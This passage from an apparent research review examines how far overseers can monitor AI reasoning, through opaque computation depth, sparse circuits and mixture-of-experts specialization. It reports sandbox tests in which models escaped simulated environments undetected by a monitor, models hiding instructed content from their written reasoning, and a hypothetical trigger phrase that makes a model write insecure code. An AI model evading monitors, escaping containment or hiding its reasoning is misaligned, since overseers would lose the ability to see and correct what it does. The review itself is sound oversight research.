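By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep splitting it between model size and data as they have, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

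Among recent models, Kimi-K3 is deeper than its size would suggest because it uses a partly recurrent form of attention, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a mild reason for concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep mainly because it repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure works on 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high depth that results a flaw in their definition.

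The depth of computation between readable steps in DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, depends heavily on whether people can read what it passes between revisions. The model starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises all of them up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends likely tokens. If the vectors are unreadable, the longest path runs through every revision, and Engels and colleagues put the depth at 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on. If people can read everything passed between revisions, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is a worst case.

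Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors hold anything beyond readable tokens. They reduced each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 user prompts, most of these tokens were guesses at the final text. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled a word within ten positions in the final text.

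Some of DiffusionGemma's reasoning disappeared before the text was finished. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and only then replaced it. A monitor that read only the finished text would miss a step the answer depended on. In standard tests, monitors that read the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with its sibling. However, the answers in those tests filled several canvases, which the model writes in order, much as an ordinary transformer would.

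Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma counts as a deep model because its vectors were never human-readable. Engels and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, and they have better evidence about this model because they intervened on the vectors and measured the result. But they warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make a future model's vectors more opaque, and a developer who is still choosing an architecture has no trained model on which to run such tests.

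### What models already do without writing

Low depth limits how much a model can reason without writing, but a model can get closer to that limit without becoming deeper. UK AISI based its warning about frontier models on tests it runs before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

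It's unclear how much of this jump came from greater depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but they think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning also improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Better models apparently do more useful computation in the steps they have.

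Limited depth may force a model to write something down on a hard problem, but what it writes can still be incomplete or misleading. When UK AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this kind of control. UK AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models withhold reasoning in ordinary use.

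Another UK AISI test suggests what overseers would lose if they could no longer rely on models' written reasoning. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes (closed-off environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网科技, this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

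Finally, depth doesn't measure parallel work. A thousand agents that exchange raw activations may be no deeper than one agent that reasons in vectors for just as long, yet they can do far more computation without writing anything readable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the most arithmetic that any group of models can do while linked by something other than readable tokens.

### Depth in local systems

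Strict locality replaces a few wide steps with many narrow ones. This can make a system very deep, as a count for the maze automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues shows. At each of the automaton's 13,000 steps on the largest mazes, every cell updates its 16 numbers as follows, counted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules:

| Operation | Depth |
|---|---|
| Form weighted sums over nine cells, with four sets of weights | 1 + 4 = 5 |
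| Combine the resulting 64 numbers and a constant in each of 128 neurons, and apply the non-linear function | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 |
| Combine the 128 neurons' outputs and a constant into a change for each of the cell's 16 numbers | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Multiply the change by 0 or 1, depending on whether the cell updates, and add it to the old state | 2 |
| Total per step | 25 |

The first row assumes that each weighted sum covers one channel at a time, which fits the published total of about 10,000 weights. If only the maze and the final answer are readable, the opaque serial depth of the full run is at most

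$$13{,}000 \times 25 = 325{,}000$$

This is about 28 times the figure for Gemma 3 27B, which has more than two million times as many weights. Redwood's more powerful gates would reduce the count to about 17 per step, or 221,000 in total.

The task doesn't require nearly this much depth. Suppose a circuit ignores locality and keeps a table of the shortest known distance between every pair of cells. In each round, it tries every cell as a midpoint for every pair, which doubles the length of the routes it has covered. Sixteen rounds are enough for any route in the maze. Each round takes one addition and a minimum over 40,401 midpoints, or 17 steps, so the table is complete at a depth of 272. A cell is on the solution path if its distances to the two ends add up to the distance between them. The circuit needs about 2,000 trillion gates, whereas the automaton solves the maze with about 12 trillion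 arithmetic operations. The automaton does far less arithmetic, but an overseer has to account for a much longer sequence of steps.

A local system can still be shallow if it runs for only a few steps. The automaton for ARC-AGI puzzles has more complicated cells, with a depth of roughly 50 per step, but it runs for only 64 steps. Its total depth is a little over 3,000, which is less than Gemma 3 1B's.

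The maze automaton's opaque depth depends on whether people can read its cells' states. If they can read the whole state after every step, the depth is 25. But the displayed answer uses only 2 of the 16 numbers in each cell, and reading those two doesn't shorten the longest opaque path, because the path can run through the other 14. This limits how much people can rely on the visible trace, even though Etcheverry and colleagues can watch the search spread across the maze.

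The states are unreadable by Redwood's rule, because no pre-training gave them a human meaning and training sends gradients back through up to 100 steps of them. Training also pushes the two displayed numbers towards the finished path at every step, which rewards an early answer more than a faithful record of the search. The other 14 numbers only have to be useful to the cells. Recurrent spiking systems have the same problem when they carry unreadable state from one moment to the next.

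The method that Engels and colleagues used on DiffusionGemma could give a more direct answer. A researcher would replace every cell's state between steps with one of a few human-readable labels, such as "dead end" or "not yet explored", and see whether the automaton still solved the maze. Etcheverry and colleagues don't report such a test. If the automaton still solved the maze, an overseer could choose how often to look, and a full reading every 100 steps would reduce the opaque depth to 2,500. If it failed, the labels would be missing information that the computation uses, and reading them more often would not recover it.

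## Networks with few connections

People can oversee a network through its internal states only if they can tell what those states mean. In ordinary transformers, superposition makes this difficult. One remedy is to remove most of the connections. A neuron with only a few inputs and outputs has little room to mix concepts, and a person can trace all its connections by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI on small language models trained on Python code.

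### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues start with an ordinary transformer. After each training update, their program keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it gradually lowers the share it keeps, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The training algorithm still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes it large enough.

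The models also limit activity mildly, letting only the largest quarter of the activations through at many points in the network. One component, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, stays dense. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

This design allows a model's size and its number of connections to be set separately. Making a model of a given size sparser gave it smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, since a wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places to put them.

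### Cutting out a circuit

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they leave the weights alone and train a set of switches:

1. Every node gets a switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream.
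2. A node that is off keeps its average value from the training data, whatever the input.
3. Training adjusts the switches to reduce errors on the task, with a charge for every node that stays on.
4. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

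The procedure guarantees that a circuit is sufficient, because the network can still do the task with everything else frozen. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze it and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task dropped severely.

### Two circuits in detail

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also close with one. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where its sign determines the closing quote.

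The four main components of this circuit, the two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges to check, Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

In a second task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. An attention head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, which gives a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this average, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds it.

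An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because, with $k$ of them among $n$ tokens, it is proportional to $k/n$ and so shrinks as the list grows. The circuit therefore implied that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The circuit also implied that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, and such a comment caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

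The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Circuits for more complex tasks still contained some polysemantic nodes.

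### Whether the circuit matches the model

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and choosing between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction in size was less than on the other tasks.

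Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which sentences about a boy continue with "is" and sentences about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model would not have learned the nonsense rule from the stories, so pruning must have assembled that behaviour from parts that serve other purposes.

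Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two names always differ in gender, a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on sentences with names of different genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs followed only the second rule. An overseer who trusted one of these circuits would have predicted the wrong behaviour on new sentences where both names had the same gender.

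Switching off many nodes at once allows this kind of error because the search can remove parts whose effects cancel, or leave a weak signal that later rescaling amplifies. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits in these models. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the pruning method, particularly this version, than against sparse training. The bracket circuit's predictions held in the full model, which is a harder test.

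Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing excluded nodes' values with their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace them with values the nodes take on other inputs, and their circuits don't fully pass it. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the worst choice. Methods for dense models can mislead in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a model's neurons with learned features. In the paper's toy model, whose mechanism was known, the tool could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same output.

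### Explaining one weight at a time

Another approach avoids choosing a task at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes a short rule, as a Python function, for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where rule $f$ holds, then

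$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect while its opposite recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules too broad to be informative. For one weight in the Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from", and it recovered the whole effect.

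The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed on one new stretch of text, and the share with a rule that passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One new text | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense research model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

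The two story models offer the best comparison because they have the same architecture, and the sparse one did about six times as well on the stricter test. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The percentages can shift by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, but that can still be useful. For example, one neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers, and rules for its nine input weights broke this down into one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers and a few other cases.

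Limiting how many neurons are active at once can also make neurons readable, even when they have many connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, keeping the weights dense but letting only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at a time. A language model that had read a description of a neuron could predict whether a new passage would activate it with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction.

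Those 12 neurons have far more weights than 12 nodes of a weight-sparse circuit. Each reads from and writes to a residual stream of 256 numbers, so together they have $12 \times 512 = 6{,}144$ weights. Like Drori's test, this one set all other neurons to zero, so it may have the same weakness. Arora, Wu and colleagues go further in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reporting that the MLP neurons of ordinary dense models are as sparse a set of units as the features extracted with separately trained tools. If so, existing models may already provide some of what sparse training offers.

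### Cost, and links to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. They don't work well with weights scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse models would be less efficient, because it would need space for wires to carry each weight individually.

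Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems in November 2026. In exchange, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights make it certain that the interactions between neurons really are sparse. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in dense models.

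One way to connect a sparse model to a dense one is with bridges, which are pairs of simple learned maps, one from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and one back. Gao and colleagues place a bridge before every attention and MLP block and train the bridges together with the sparse model. They train the maps to translate activations accurately, and also to keep predictions close to the dense model's when a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

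A researcher can then alter a concept in the sparse model and translate the change to the dense model. In one test, the team changed the number that represents the quote type from double to single, then applied the translated change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to the representation of whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two examples suggest that the models share some concepts, but not that the sparse model accounts for everything the dense one does.

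Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. An algorithm alternates between improving $A$ with $B$ fixed and improving $B$ with $A$ fixed, until $AB$ closely approximates $W$ on activations from real text. Researchers can then switch the units on and off as they would neurons.

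For a single matrix in GPT-2 small, this method needed a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for methods that train a replacement. It also worked on one matrix of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The team then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Errors accumulated from layer to layer, so the team fine-tuned the nonzero values without adding connections.

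| GPT-2 small with 26.77 million nonzero weights in its layers | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Trained sparse from the start | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

The decomposition matched sparse training while using less than 1% as much text. The two methods' circuits were roughly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model that was sparse from the start barely harmed performance or even improved it, so those circuits failed the necessity test, which the decomposed model's circuits passed on all four tasks.

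The model in this comparison was much less sparse, with about 68% of its weights removed, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. The fine-tuning rewarded predicting text well rather than matching the original GPT-2, so the result may have drifted from the model it was meant to explain. In Qwen3.5-27B, only one matrix was replaced, and the rest of the model stayed dense.

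### Penalising distance

Sparse training limits how many connections a neuron has, but it doesn't matter to the method where they lead. Brain-inspired modular training adds a preference for short ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in an imaginary two- or three-dimensional space and trained the network to minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

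where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error, $w_{ij}$ the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ the distance between them, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They apply a similar charge to each neuron's constant term. If all the distances are equal, this reduces to an ordinary penalty for sparsity.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave two neurons stuck far apart even though they work together. The program therefore regularly tries swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, and keeps the swap if it shortens the wiring. Swapping doesn't change the function the network computes. It makes the diagram easier to read, but by itself it doesn't remove any path along which information could travel.

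On small problems, the diagrams revealed the structure of the task. For example, when two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Errors on three formula-fitting tasks rose by factors of about 1.3 to 11 but stayed small. Every experiment ran on a laptop-class processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues did not know whether the method would work on larger problems.

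Visible modules were not always independent. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three clear modules, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a form of voting. Someone who deleted one module because it looked separate would have broken the whole function.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested which part of the training method is responsible for its effect. He trained networks on handwritten digits and searched them for the neurons (the "circuit") that detect circles and straight lines. The table shows how far the circuit's output was from the full network's, so lower is better.

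| Training method | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Sparsity | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Sparsity and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Sparsity and swapping | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| All three | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Sparsity alone provided 86% of the improvement for circles and 99% for straight lines. The rest of the method may have helped with circles, but for straight lines the differences between the penalised networks were well within the margin of error. Swapping also raised the memory needed for training by about half. These results come from one kind of small network, but they suggest that having few connections helped more than keeping them short.

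Later studies extended the idea but did not settle whether it works at scale. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied it to recurrent networks that learn 20 cognitive tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied it to reinforcement learning and added methods for finding the modules. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a related penalty that encourages a map-like arrangement of neurons. The neurons responsible for a prediction became more concentrated, but single neurons were no more likely to stand for one concept. An overseer could therefore find the relevant region more easily but might still be unable to interpret it.

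Training for clusterability dispenses with positions. The designer assigns neurons to groups in advance and penalises connections between groups. A simple version of the penalty is the share of total squared weight that crosses a boundary:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{g(i) \ne g(j)} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of neuron $i$. A network with $P = 0$ consists of separate networks.

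Filan and colleagues found that small networks could become more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), however, reports that enforcing clusterability hurt accuracy and that the modules didn't take on meaningful roles. The penalty only rewards weak links between groups, so a group can satisfy it even if it holds an arbitrary mixture of functions. The study proposes making modules compete during training instead. With sparse competition, each module had to work alone, while dense training produced specialists that relied on one another.

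### From a chosen task to the whole model

Distant parts of a network can influence each other within a few steps even when each neuron has few connections. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells where every cell reads its eight neighbours, a signal needs 999 steps to travel between opposite corners. If each cell instead reads eight cells chosen at random, the number of connections stays the same, but the number of cells that can influence a given cell grows up to eightfold with every step. Since $8^7$ is about 2.1 million, most of the million cells can influence it within seven steps.

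Weight sparsity doesn't favour short connections. In the string-closing circuit, neurons in the first layer pass information directly to an attention head in layer 10 through the residual stream. A sparse transformer keeps this shortcut, and its attention heads still have access to earlier text. Sparsity gives an overseer fewer links to inspect, but two parts of the network can still coordinate through any link that remains.

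Pruning also misses behaviour outside the chosen task. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in its input. None of the 20 tasks contains the phrase, so pruning removes the nodes for this behaviour, which don't affect any of the tasks. The remaining circuits can be small, sufficient and necessary, and perfectly describe how the model does each task, while the full model still has the hidden behaviour. The spare edges hint that something is missing. In the string-closing example, 32 of the 41 edges serve purposes that the task doesn't reveal.

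Explaining every weight across ordinary text comes closer to covering the whole model, but most nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation. The method also handles rare behaviour poorly. If a weight matters only after a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, removing it barely changes the average loss, and the test probably won't contain the phrase. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that scores were least trustworthy for weights with tiny average effects. An overseer who ignored those weights could miss the ones a rare trigger depends on.

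The behaviours that worry overseers most are also likely to need larger circuits. Commenting on leogao's 2025 Alignment Forum announcement of the sparse-transformer work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. This would take much less work than fully explaining a frontier model. But someone has to choose the inputs, and the resulting circuits can explain only the kinds of deception those inputs bring out.

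## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model hold

Weight-sparse networks cost far more to run than dense ones of similar ability. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are sparse in a way that saves money, because each token uses only some of the weights. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) puts the share at 2 to 15%. If each expert also held the knowledge for one subject, the architecture would already divide the network in a way that is useful to overseers. They could check the routing record to see which subjects a model was drawing on, and remove a subject by deleting an expert. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialize by subject.

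### How a layer selects its experts

An MoE layer replaces a transformer's MLP block with $E$ parallel blocks, the experts, and a router. The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. It multiplies $h$, the token's residual-stream vector after rescaling, to give every expert a score:

$$g = Ph$$

The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into positive weights $s_e$ and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions:

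$$y = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\, F_e(h)$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected experts and $F_e$ is the function that expert $e$ computes. The layer then adds $y$ to the residual stream. Each layer normally has its own router and experts, and some designs include shared experts that run on every token.

Without intervention, training tends to favour a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

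$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

The softmax function turns a token's scores into shares that add up to 1. The penalty is zero when every expert's average share over the $N$ tokens is $1/E$.

Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert can process from one batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives the cap as $C = \gamma \bar{N}$, where $\bar{N}$ is the average number of tokens per expert and $\gamma$ is a factor the operator chooses. The expert does not process tokens over the cap. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes how this can disadvantage tokens late in a text, because earlier tokens have already used up the expert's capacity. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) points out that a cap can also let one user's tokens affect the processing of another's in the same batch.

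### What routing leaves connected

Experts in the same layer run in parallel, and none of them receives another's output. But an expert can receive the output of experts in earlier layers through the residual stream they share. The router determines whether an expert in layer 10 runs, but it doesn't prevent that expert from using what an expert in layer 3 added to the stream.

The two experts can process different tokens. Attention heads are not part of any expert, so an expert that ran only on the third word of a text can pass information through them to one that runs only on the three-hundredth. The only restriction is that, within a single pass, experts in later layers can't send information back to those in earlier layers, because the stream at any layer contains expert output only from earlier layers (*Meta Expert*, 2026).

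Earlier experts and attention also influence which experts run later, because every router reads the same stream. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between attention heads and expert selection. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The first layer used mostly the same experts in both cases, but the overlap was smaller in later layers, where attention had mixed in more of the context.

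A router also responds to only a small part of what passes through the stream. With 64 experts, it reduces a vector of, say, 4,096 numbers to 64 scores, so the vector can change in at least $4{,}096 - 64 = 4{,}032$ independent directions without affecting which experts that layer selects. Information could pass between two experts along those directions. Switching off an expert removes its contribution but doesn't close any channel between the others.

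### Cleaner neurons or a wider search

Routing could still make the contents of each expert easier to read. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six MoE models with six dense ones, using 58 concepts. These were parts of speech, elements of computer code and of the typesetting language LaTeX, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept, they proceeded as follows:

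1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. For dense models, they kept them all.
3. They picked the neurons whose activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on three quarters of the tokens.
4. They tested it on the remaining quarter and reported the best result from any expert or, for a dense model, from any layer.

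The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples the classifier finds). If a classifier scores well using only one neuron, that neuron probably represents the concept.

A classifier that used one neuron often scored close to its best possible result on MoE models but did much worse on dense models. The gap narrowed as the classifier used more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model, beat its dense relative OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many weights per token. Models with sparser routing had the cleanest neurons.

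But reporting the best result favours whichever model offers more candidates. The table, calculated from the model sizes that Herbst and colleagues list, shows how much the number of candidates differed between models.

| Model | Experts active per token | Experts or dense layers to choose from | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | about 352,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | about 350,000 |
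| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | about 3.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | about 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | about 4.7 million |

Luck alone can produce a large gap between the best expert and the best dense layer. Suppose every expert and every dense layer had a true accuracy of 80% at identifying a concept. Each dense layer was tested on 1,250 tokens, but an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives only a sixteenth of them, or about 78. If results varied independently, the best of 6,144 experts would score about 95%, and the best of 36 dense layers about 82%. This assumes that the best expert and layer were chosen by their reported test scores, which seems likely because the data had only a training part and a test part. The same problem affects the trend with sparser routing, since the models with the sparsest routing also have many more experts than Mixtral.

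Filtering the tokens gives MoE models another advantage. The samples were balanced before filtering, but the router may send an expert mostly examples of the concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples, a classifier that always predicts "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data.

The filter reflects a real effect of routing. If a neuron would respond to two concepts but the router only ever sends it one of them, the neuron has a single meaning in practice. But the test ignores examples that went to other experts, so an overseer who watched only a neuron with a perfect score might miss most of a concept's appearances.

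*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) provides independent evidence that experts need less superposition. It shows that, in a very simple setting, an MoE model with enough experts can match a dense model while giving each concept its own neuron. The direction of Herbst and colleagues' result is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, count examples routed elsewhere as misses, and allow the same number of choices among groups of neurons in dense models.

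### One task or many

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. They ran two million tokens through each model and collected the passages in which each expert added most to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of an expert's passages and wrote a one-sentence label for it. Another language model used the label to distinguish ten more of that expert's passages from ten that had strongly activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 on this test.

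The labels mostly described narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closed LaTeX brackets, another completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B dealt with Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains such as biology.

They supported this with new sentences written to fit the labels. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected next word. However, OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight means little more than being selected by the router. They also grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters, and found that experts in late layers differed most from their layer's average when the clusters were finest. But splitting clusters can't reduce the difference between two distributions on their measure, so some of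 that increase was inevitable.

Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert and reached a different conclusion. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that represent another model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection and had a language model describe them. They then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

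If an expert held one domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would fall into about

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters of equal size. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

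An expert's features are thus more closely related than chance would predict, but they are far from sharing a single subject. The comparison with a single cluster is somewhat harsh, because a broad domain such as medicine could cover several of the 50 clusters. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have separated features that belonged together. And counting clusters gives a feature that accounts for most of an expert's work the same weight as one that rarely matters.

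### Why unrelated features share an expert

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is interference. Concepts that often appear together are hard to store in the same neurons because their signals mix. Herbs and compiler instructions almost never appear together, so an expert can reuse its neurons for both with little confusion. This is the same superposition, but in experts rather than neurons. It also means that an expert could have many meanings even if each of its neurons has only one.

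The other explanation is load balancing. A small batch of text covers few topics, but the penalty still pushes the router to use all the experts equally. Tokens about one topic therefore have to spread across all of them.

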